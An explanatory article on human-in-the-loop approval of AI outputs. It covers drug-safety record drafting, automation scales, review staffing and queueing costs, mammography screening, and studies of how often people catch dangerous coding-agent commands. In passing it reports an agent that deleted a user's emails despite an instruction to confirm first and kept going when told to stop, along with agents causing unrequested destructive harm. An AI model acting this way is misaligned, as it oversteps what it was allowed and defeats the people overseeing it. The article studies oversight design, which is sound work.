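# Human-in-the-loop oversight: approving each AI output before it takes effect

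## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, nothing an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces takes effect until a person approves it. This person, the reviewer, can approve, change or reject each output. Programmers do this when they approve a command before a coding assistant runs it, and drug companies do it when software drafts records relevant to patient safety. The phrase "human in the loop" also has looser meanings, some of which allow the system to act before a person approves the output.

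### One record, step by step

Suppose a nurse writes to a drug company that a patient fainted an hour after taking the first dose of a new tablet. The company has to turn the letter into an individual case safety report, the standard record of one patient's suspected adverse reaction to a medicine. This work is part of pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines. A large language model fills in the record with the patient's age, the drug, the dose, the event and the sender's profession, all taken from the letter. A safety specialist must approve the record before it enters the company's database.

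*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes a pilot of this kind at a drug company. The company's software first converted the source documents to a uniform format. It then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a template of the fields to fill, with hints on where in the document to find each fact, and matched the answers to the permitted values where a field had a fixed list. Specialists saw the filled-in fields alongside a copy of the source in which the software had highlighted the terms it used. The model extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, and specialists corrected 2.4 of them by hand. That count includes only the errors that somebody noticed. The pilot was also small, with four professionals divided between the manual and the assisted process, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

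In a working system, the approval of the nurse's report would go like this:

1. The software holds the draft outside the safety database. Nobody downstream can use it yet, so no count of fainting cases goes up and no regulator receives a copy.
2. The specialist opens the draft next to the nurse's letter, with the relevant passages highlighted.
3. The specialist approves the draft, changes it or rejects it. After a change, the corrected version goes forward. After a rejection, somebody fills in the record by hand or the software drafts it again, and the new draft needs an approval of its own.
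4. The software records the decision under the specialist's name, with the time, the version and any changes.
5. The record enters the database and starts to count.

The order of the steps matters more than what the screen shows. If the software wrote to the database before asking the specialist, the page and its buttons could look exactly the same, but a wrong dose would already be in the data. The name in the fourth step matters because somebody has to answer for the record. In the GPT-4 pilot, the team that handled incoming cases took on accountability for the check, while the company that held the licence to sell the medicine kept ultimate accountability.

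### What the person approves, and what silence means

Approvals vary widely in scope, and the smallest covers a single action. AI agents carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and their designers often have them ask the user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this makes the user an overseer as well. The user sees one request, such as a request to delete a file, and answers yes or no. These requests can come so often that users stop paying close attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue.

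An agent can instead present a plan and ask the user to approve it all at once. The user then has fewer questions to answer, but a plan is only a forecast of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to take a shortcut by treating the plan as a reliable stand-in for the actions themselves. If the agent carries out the steps without asking again, the user was in the loop only for the plan.

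One approval covers about seventy fields in a case such as the nurse's report, and it may cover far more in a document. *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) discusses language models that draft validation documents, which a company uses to show that a computer system does what it should. The model can draft a package of these documents in minutes, where people needed weeks. People then verify and refine the requirements.

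Under EU rules, a named expert must certify each batch of medicine before release, and that one decision covers every vial in the batch. Suppose a camera system on the production line has already removed the cracked vials automatically. A person is then in the loop for the release of the batch, but not for the camera's decision about each vial. Saying that a process "has a human in the loop" therefore tells us little unless we know which outputs a person must approve.

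Reviewers are also sometimes absent or behind on their work, so the designer of the process has to decide what happens when nobody responds. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, gives a scale of automation on which two neighbouring levels differ on this point. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation only if the human approves. At level 6, it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. The two may be hard to tell apart while the reviewer is at the desk, but when the reviewer is away, the level 6 system still acts. Only level 5 is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, because at level 6 an output can take effect without anyone having approved it. A veto window may still be a reasonable design for some purposes.

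Holding every output until somebody answers can also cause problems. Drug companies have deadlines for sending many case reports to regulators, and a draft that waits too long can put the company in breach. A sensible process would pass the unanswered draft to a second reviewer or a supervisor.

In other settings there is no time to hold an output for approval. Sheridan considers automation that detects a possible collision between aircraft and alerts the controller, who may not have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft. Where a person must act within a well-defined window, Sheridan thinks the automation had better take control, at least to give the person more time. But Sheridan is unsure whether anyone can define such situations well enough, or say how long the machine should wait first. A safety record can usually wait some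 hours, which is a large part of why approval suits paperwork better than flying.

### Before or after the effect

In synchronous approval, the process waits for a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Review after the fact can find errors and lead to corrections, but only once the output has taken effect.

How many outputs people check is separate from when they check them. CIOMS describes retrospective checks that cover either a sample of a system's outputs or all of them. A company whose staff went through the whole week's records every Friday would check every output but approve none before it took effect. Phrases such as "100% human review" are therefore ambiguous unless we know when the review happens.

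One case in the CIOMS report combines a check of every output with a check of a sample. A contractor receives reports of side effects for a drug company, many of them in languages other than English. An AI tool translates these, and a human translator verifies every translation and edits it where necessary. The drug company then checks a defined sample of results from the whole intake process, including translations. The translator can keep a wrong translation out of the record, while the company's later check serves more to show whether the contractor's work as a whole is good enough.

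In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Its weakness is that the person must notice a problem before stepping in. Sheridan quotes the report on the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco, in which the automatic throttle changed to a mode that does not control airspeed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer could all have seen the change, but none of them noted it. An approval step removes this difficulty because the process stops until someone makes a decision, though it doesn't guarantee that the person reviews the output carefully.

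Human-in-command refers to the wider power to decide whether, when and how to use an AI system. The head of a drug safety department exercises this power by switching off the drafting tool after a run of bad records, even if they have never looked at a draft. One system can have all three kinds of oversight. For example, the department head decides to use the tool, an analyst tracks its monthly error rate, and specialists approve each record.

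### Where the phrase comes from

The idea that control comes in degrees is older than the current interest in AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, in work on designing a better air traffic control system, listed what people do better and what machines do better. Machines were better at speed and repetitive work, and people at judgement and inductive reasoning. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) recounts the later criticism that such a list encourages engineers to look for places to replace people with machines.

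In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. The operator could direct every movement or leave part of the job to a computer. They proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not, according to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (O'Reilly).

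In the ten-level version that Cummings gives, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, a few of them or a single one, and the human acts. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and decides whether to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human. Sheridan's 2014 list has nine levels, but levels 5 and 6 are the same in both.

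Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though its inventors never intended it to. They also objected that it divides tasks between human and computer but barely covers how the two might work together. The second objection seems sound for a cockpit or a design studio. It has less force for approvals, where the main question is who has the authority to let an output take effect, because the scale defines that quite precisely.

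The phrase "human in the loop" has other sources besides automation research. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three lineages that have become mixed as companies deployed AI systems on a large scale. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent unintended harm. With autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's interactions with the system train the model further.

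One person can fill all of these roles at once. The translator who corrects a machine translation keeps an error out of a patient's record, authorises the text, and supplies a correction that the contractor uses in its regular updates to the translation model. But an engineer may also speak of a human in the loop when someone only labels pictures to train a model, without stopping or authorising anything. The strict sense is closest to the usage in weapons policy, because there the action depends on the authorisation. Some of the military thinking has reached medicine fairly directly. When CIOMS mentions the "human on many loops", an idea about how to monitor several AI models at once, it cites a 2024 article on what health AI can learn from war.

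### Definitions that conflict

Given this ancestry, the definitions unsurprisingly disagree, sometimes within one document. The executive summary of the CIOMS report calls a decision "in the loop" when it is the end result of an interaction between human and machine. It uses "on the loop" for a machine that makes a decision autonomously "or otherwise returns a result that is checked by a human". In the case of the nurse's letter, the model returns a filled-in record and a specialist checks it. By the second definition the specialist is on the loop, even though the record has no effect without the specialist's approval. By the first, the specialist is also in the loop, since the final record is surely the result of an interaction.

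Further on, CIOMS adopts the definitions in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. These define human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" of the system, and human-on-the-loop as the capability to intervene during design and to monitor the system in operation. Because the first definition requires only a capability, a system in which people could step into every decision but never do would seem to meet it. So would a system at Sheridan's level 6, where the output goes ahead unless somebody objects. The strict sense also requires that a person actually decide each time.

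CIOMS uses its own terms inconsistently. Its chapter on human oversight gives quality checks of a deployed system as an example of humans on the loop. But its chapter on risk and the account of the translation tool both call full human review and quality control of outputs human-in-the-loop. CIOMS does warn that the boundaries between the terms vary from source to source.

A regulator's database receives about 8,000 new reports of side effects a day, and some of them describe the same event in the same patient. A program groups these reports, picks the most representative one and flags the others as duplicates, so that later calculations can leave them out. CIOMS says that a separate tool keeps medical reviewers "in-the-loop", because they can inspect a group of duplicates and confirm or change the chosen report while they study a series of cases. It also says that people cannot review and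 confirm the program's daily output. Both statements are correct. Reviewers can correct the groups they open, but the program's decisions stand for the groups that nobody opens, so in the strict sense nobody is in the loop for those.

The draft EU rules on AI in drug manufacturing use the phrase differently again. They would form Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines. According to *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a note from ECA, which publishes GMP newsletters, the phrase in the draft refers to a model that informs a human operator's decision. The manufacturer must describe the operator's responsibilities, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records. A review of every output, which defines the strict sense of the phrase, may also be required, depending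 on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer has tested the model.

Mitchell and colleagues have the broadest definition. They use the term for development and deployment in which people actively take part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. This fairly describes how people use the term, but it means that two companies can both report a human in the loop when one holds every output until someone approves it and the other collects ratings from its users.

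### Five stages of autonomy

The medicines industry has a scale that avoids some of this confusion by describing what the AI and the people do. It comes from the *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), whose GAMP guides cover computer systems in regulated work. Stockton and colleagues set out the scale's five stages, which apply to the AI part of a larger computer system.

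| Stage | What the AI part does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in parallel to the process, with no influence on decisions | Decide without it, and can collect its inputs and outputs for study |
| 2 | Supports a decision | Take an active decision on every output |
| 3 | Carries out a step and makes decisions in it | Control and correct |
| 4 | Carries out a step, controls itself, and signals when inputs or outputs leave a specified range | Intervene when they get a signal |
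| 5 | Carries out a step, and controls and corrects itself | Have no set part in the individual decision |

Stage 2 is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense. The guide's wording requires an active decision on every output, which excludes both consent by silence and checks on a sample. Stage 2 would cover levels 2 to 5 on Sheridan's scale, a wide range. Stockton and colleagues put the analysis of medical images at this stage because a radiologist makes the final assessment and decides what it means for treatment. They also put most software for the intake of side-effect reports there, because a person verifies what the model extracted. The radiologist forms a judgement using the model's output as one source among others, whereas the specialist at the drug company turns the model's own text into the official record. If the specialist is careless, the model has in effect written that record.

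The line between stages 2 and 3 is less clear than it looks in the table. "Control and correction" by a human user could mean that the user must approve each decision before it takes effect, or that the user can undo it later. Stockton and colleagues assign the drafting of validation documents to stage 3, but they describe people verifying and refining the draft, which could also fit stage 2. The simplest test is whether the draft has any effect before somebody signs it. If it has none, a person is in the loop, regardless of which stage the company assigns it to.

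Stage 4 is easier to recognise. Automated inspection of injectable medicines looks for cracks in the container, particles in the solution and wrong filling levels, without an inspector checking each vial. People work out beforehand which defects can occur and how they would show up in the data, and afterwards watch for signs that the model's performance is slipping.

A stage describes a particular use of a model, and a company can move that use to a different stage. Once a model has shown that it extracts information reliably and consistently, Stockton and colleagues expect that companies may consider stage 3 or even stage 4 for recurring kinds of case. The same model could then file a familiar type of report by itself but still have to wait for a specialist to read the nurse's letter.

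## How much time and output does approving everything cost?

Suppose a company's software drafts 1,000 records a day and a reviewer needs six minutes to check each one properly. The checks take 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can manage six productive hours a day, the company needs 17 reviewers. Each additional minute per record adds almost three more.

This assumes that all 17 reviewers come to work every day. In their study of Norwegian breast screening, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) counted 180 working days a year per radiologist instead of the standard 226, to allow for sick leave, training and professional discussions. With the same allowance, the company would need to employ about 21 reviewers to have 17 at work each day.

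Even then, the team has hardly any spare capacity. Seventeen reviewers can check 1,020 records a day. If one is ill and nobody fills in, the other sixteen can check 960, and the backlog grows by 40 a day.

### How much faster can the work go?

Faster drafting doesn't shorten the check, so checking time limits how many cases a person can finish. Suppose a case takes 30 minutes by hand, 24 to write and 6 to check. If software writes the draft instantly but the check still takes 6 minutes, one person can finish at most five cases in the time one used to take. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

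The check may also take longer than six minutes. Someone who has just written a record already knows the source, whereas the reviewer of a machine's draft has to read both the source and the draft. If the check takes 12 minutes, the company can produce at most 2.5 times as much as before.

Errors that get past the reviewer reduce the gain further. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, count the average human time for an AI-drafted task as

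review time + (probability that an error escapes × average time to repair it).

Suppose the check takes 12 minutes, one draft in ten has an error that escapes, and each repair takes an hour. The average is then 18 minutes per case, and output rises by a factor of only 1.7. (People make errors too, so for a fair comparison the 30 minutes by hand should include the repair of those.)

The same accounting shows when a drafting tool can help an overloaded team keep up. If 250 cases arrive each day and each takes 30 minutes by hand, the team has 125 hours of work. Suppose it has only 100 hours available. If the tool saves 12 minutes per case, the team must use it for more than half of the cases before the backlog stops growing. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the tool will look better than it is if customers or another department have to deal with the errors that get past review, because the team's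 time records then leave out the repairs.

### How long does each output wait?

In synchronous approval, a record can spend much longer in the queue than on the reviewer's screen. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(service rate − arrival rate). For a reviewer who can handle 10 records an hour, this gives:

| Records arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
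|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

When 8 records arrive per hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, yet the average record takes 30 minutes to clear, including six minutes of review. Raising arrivals to 9.5 per hour increases the work by less than a fifth but quadruples that average time to two hours.

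The formula assumes that one reviewer takes records in order of arrival. It also assumes that records arrive at random at a constant average rate, that review times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that no record leaves the queue undecided. The results are long-run averages, so the ten-hour delay would take many days to build up.

Records get through much faster when several reviewers share one queue. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that such a queue remains stable only if the arrival rate stays below the number of reviewers times each one's work rate. (The paper uses "human-in-the-loop" loosely, since only the cases that the software cannot settle go to a person.) The 17 reviewers in the staffing example narrowly meet this condition, as they are busy 98% of the time.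 If each had a separate queue, a record would take about five hours on average. With one shared queue, the standard formula gives about 22 minutes, and an eighteenth reviewer would cut this to about 9. So a company that approves everything should probably pool its reviewers and hire slightly more than the minimum needed to keep up with arrivals. Pooling works only if any reviewer can judge any record, and specialists often can't.

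Waiting time also depends on how much review times vary. If every check took exactly six minutes, the 30-minute delay in the table would fall to 18. Bartolucci and Vivo think AI assistance tends to make review times vary more, because most drafts need only a quick check while a few contain errors that take a long time to handle.

In the paper's main example, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person spends 30 minutes checking the output, and 15% of the time must also make a repair that averages over two hours. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51. But if one task arrives every two hours, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes before anyone starts on it, compared with 33 minutes by hand. The wait is shorter with AI only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, where the manual team is close to its limit. These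 numbers are illustrative, and it is unclear how often they resemble a real office.

A long queue may also change how people review, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who weighs that delay against the loss from letting an error through. This reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises with congestion. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then no longer check a draft with a one-in-four chance of error. Where the rules require approval of every output, that means approving the draft without reading it.

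### What does approval cost programmers?

There are fewer measurements of lost output than models of it, but Anthropic has published one. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running most commands. Since August 2026, the default on most plans has been "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of auto mode among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposals to merge a set of code changes into a project). If auto mode caused the whole difference, then approving actions by hand reduced these programmers' output by a fifth.

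That is far from certain, because those who switched to auto mode may already have been the heaviest users, or had longer tasks, better automatic tests or less to lose from a mistake. Any of these could raise their output with or without the prompts. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for such differences. Pull requests also vary in size, and a programmer can split the same work into more of them. A trial that randomly assigned programmers to the two modes would resolve most of these doubts. Until then, the 25% figure is better evidence that approvals noticeably reduce output than of how much they reduce it.

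The figure also doesn't compare review with no review. At Adobe, one of the customers Anthropic describes, engineers no longer approve each command from agents running in auto mode, but they still review the agents' finished pull requests before merging them into the shared code.

When every command needs approval, work stops whenever nobody is available to answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three pull requests in the morning. If each command had needed approval, the agent would have stopped at the first prompt and waited for the engineer to wake up. Vorwerck also reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the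 previous default.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) timed approvals by people who don't write software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride or deleting a file. Participants who were asked about every action spent 142 seconds on approvals, about eight seconds per decision. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participants, who spent 120 seconds on them. So 44% fewer prompts reduced the time by only about 16%. The remaining prompts were probably harder, since they included all seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

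A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "ask before spending money". They saw 10.9 prompts on average and spent 129 seconds, including the time to write the rules. The estimate of this saving is so uncertain that the rules may have saved no time. Yan expects rules to save time over a longer day, since people write them only once, but in the experiment more unrequested actions also got through under the rules. The participants had no other work to return to, so the timings leave out the time lost when somebody is interrupted in the middle of a task.

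### What has AI saved in breast screening?

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, so researchers can count how many readings AI saves. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI assigned each examination to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that this cut reading workload by 44%, and that routine use of AI in a Danish region cut it by 33.5%.

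The Swedish saving did not lead to more missed cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared the rates of cancers found after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which met the trial's test for AI being no worse.

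De Vries and colleagues used data from 10,889 women in north-east Scotland to simulate replacing the second reader with AI whenever the AI agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need to come back. People also looked again at cases that only the AI found suspicious. The number of human readings would fall by 31% if one person decided the disputed cases, but by only 19% if three people did. The extra human review that an AI system adds can therefore offset a good part of the reading it saves.

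A large cut in readings may also save only a small part of radiologists' total working time. Norway screened about 247,000 women in 2024. Allowing one minute per reading (the measured average was 41 seconds), Hovda and colleagues estimate that double reading takes 6.5 person-years. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about half of that, but only 4.5% of the total work of radiologists at the breast centres, who spend most of their time on other things. If the share of women called back for further tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take about 4.6 person-years, more than the AI had saved.

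In the Swedish, Scottish and Norwegian designs, a radiologist still reads every examination, and the saving comes from dropping the second reader. The Norwegian estimate puts the remaining reading at about 3.3 person-years for the whole country. Having a radiologist read every examination is feasible because each reading takes a minute. At six minutes each, the same mammograms would need nearly 20 person-years.

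A label from the AI may also shorten the time a reviewer spends on each case. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), radiologists who could see the AI's tags spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. It is hard to tell how much of the difference the tag caused, because normal images are presumably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time the readings made without AI.

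### How do people get around the prompts?

The calculations so far assume that people answer the requests they receive, but many programmers arrange not to receive them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python script allows nearly everything, since a script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

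Some of this may be harmless, for instance where the agent works on a disposable copy of a project. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the actions had gone through on automatic approval. Some users had turned off the approval step by choosing a mode that allows everything, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how risky automatic approval is in general.

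Repeated approvals are also poor evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work, without trusting the agent any more than before. A tool that learned from these approvals when to stop asking could treat clicks made out of fatigue as permission to act alone. Refusing can also create more work, because agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, and the user may have to decide on that route too.

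These workarounds add to the drawbacks of requiring approval for everything. If a company's programmers switch off the prompts in a quarter of their sessions, as Claude Code's users do, the company has no approval step in those sessions and still loses time to interruptions in the others. Meanwhile, its written policy still requires a person to approve every action.

### What happens when volume outgrows the reviewers?

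Hiring can solve the staffing problem for a fixed volume, but volume may keep growing. If the company's volume of 1,000 records a day grew by 30% a year, the company would need about 62 reviewers at their desks after five years instead of 17.

Naito (2026) generalizes this in *Flow-by-Flow*. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time a proper review of one output takes, and C the reviewers' available time. Reviewers can properly review everything only if V × L ≤ C. If V × L stays above C, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention. Naito argues that review then becomes nominal. Approvals continue and the institution appears to function, but the signatures no longer show that anyone has checked the work.

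Training and hiring tend to raise review capacity by a roughly constant amount each year, whereas AI-assisted output can grow by a constant percentage. If it does, the review load eventually exceeds capacity, however large capacity is at the start. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6). Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by just 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before the load exceeds capacity.

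More accurate screening software doesn't necessarily reduce harmful approvals. If it halves the error rate while applications to a regulator triple, harmful approvals rise by half.

Naito limits the argument to fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical test can show that the work is correct, a person or organisation is responsible for the result, and anyone may submit work. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. In December 2025, applications to Japan's patent office were about 2.7 times November's total, which the trade press linked to AI drafting. A hospital with a fixed staff doesn't meet the conditions, because the volume it reviews depends on its caseload. A company that reviews its own software's drafts seems closer to the hospital, since it can slow the software down.

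Evidence shows that having less time per item makes review worse. Naito cites research on US patent examiners, whose promotions cut the time they have for each application. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. But the claim that review eventually becomes nominal is a premise from Naito's earlier work, and nobody has yet measured V, L and C in an institution to see where that happens.

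Naito recommends limiting what enters review, mainly by capping reviewers' hours and the number of submissions per person. Any excess then forms a queue that managers can see. A strict approval step has the same effect if reviewers keep to their six minutes per record. If managers tell them to clear the queue every evening regardless, overloaded reviewers will rush, which is much harder to see than a queue.

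### When is the delay worth its cost?

Delay also makes approval useful, because an action blocked in advance doesn't have to be undone. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was only a sentence in the agent's input. Software that held each deletion until she clicked to approve it would have delayed her by a few seconds and could have saved the messages.

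Whether an approval is worth having depends on the loss it can be expected to avoid. Roughly, it pays if

probability of a harmful output × catch rate × loss per harmful output > cost of review + cost of delay,

where the catch rate is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer stops. Take a six-minute review by somebody who costs €60 an hour, and suppose the wait costs another €4, so that each approval costs €10. If one output in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer stops half of those, approval pays when a harmful output would do more than €20,000 of damage. A wrong dose in a patient's record could easily do that, but a badly formatted draft that anyone can correct tomorrow could not. The result is sensitive to the catch rate. If reviewers stopped only one harmful output in ten, the break-even loss would be €100,000.

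Experienced users already seem to reason this way. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* considered the type of action, what it could affect, and whether they could reverse it. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. The Nuro engineer does the same before the agent posts comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

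The comparison can be hard even with good data, as in the German screening study. In the group read with AI support, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. At 39 seconds per reading and two readings each, this took roughly 3,400 hours, or about 170 hours per cancer found. That estimate assumes that radiologists who read without the AI display worked at the same pace, and it leaves out meetings about doubtful cases. The extra scrutiny also led to further tests for 1,885 women who did not have cancer. Whether the time was well spent depends on how much the earlier diagnoses helped the 20 women and on what the radiologists would otherwise have done.

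## Do reviewers catch the errors they are asked to approve?

In the largest direct test of human approval so far, 143 of 1,053 professional testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, and the rest approved it. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks with Claude Code, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even when the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

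Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When Anthropic ran the same commands through the AI classifier that replaces these prompts in auto mode, the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. So the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. There is little sign here that people notice different things from the software.

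### How far does this result carry over?

With a sample this large, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A more serious doubt is that the testers were working in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command would have done them no harm, and they presumably wanted to finish the task. Programmers may check more carefully when their own database is at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look ordinary. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

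Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make to the default. This casts more doubt on the classifier's 89% than on the testers' 13.6%, because a company that designs both a filter and its test may unintentionally test the filter on what it is good at.

The decline over a session may have a cause besides fatigue. Testers who rush through prompts reach their fiftieth sooner, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. To separate the two explanations, a study could randomly set in advance how many prompts each tester sees before the dangerous command.

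Some evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These sessions involved real code, so the objection about the test environment doesn't apply, but users choose the two modes for different kinds of work. The comparison also doesn't measure what share of dangerous actions users caught, because it leaves out the ones they refused.

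Public accounts of accidents have a similar gap, because a user who spots a bad command and refuses it has no accident to report. This limits what can be concluded from *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which analysed incidents with coding agents and found none in which the person noticed the problem before the action began. People noticed during the action in 9 episodes, afterwards but before further effects in 5, and only once there was damage in 16.

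Other experiments have found higher catch rates. In Yan's simulated day of 18 actions, the 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, they blocked 68%. These participants had an easier job than a programmer who sees hundreds of commands and rarely needs to refuse one, because the prompts were few and in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions should have been refused.

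In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished work by giving 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers who called themselves advanced resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

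The rate also ranged from 8% on the hardest of these tasks to 75% on the easiest, so there is probably no single catch rate that holds for all reviewers and all kinds of output.

### What does a 97% approval rate prove?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

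The share of prompts that a reviewer refuses is

(share that are dangerous × catch rate) + (share that are harmless × rate of refusing harmless ones).

Suppose one in 1,000 commands sent for approval is dangerous. A reviewer who stops every dangerous command and refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the agent to try something else, approves 97% overall. A reviewer who stops no dangerous commands and refuses 3% of the harmless ones also approves 97%. When dangerous commands are rare, we can infer almost nothing about the catch rate from the approval rate. For the same reason, the approval rate could have risen from 93% to 97% because users became less careful, or because newer models proposed fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse.

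Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users may well read plans more closely, but a plan also involves matters of taste, such as how to organise a program, while few people have strong views on a command that lists the files in a folder.

Hospitals have encountered this problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. Experts who reviewed the individual cases judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians can therefore have a high override rate because they correctly dismiss useless warnings or because they neglect useful ones, and the only way to tell is to examine the cases.

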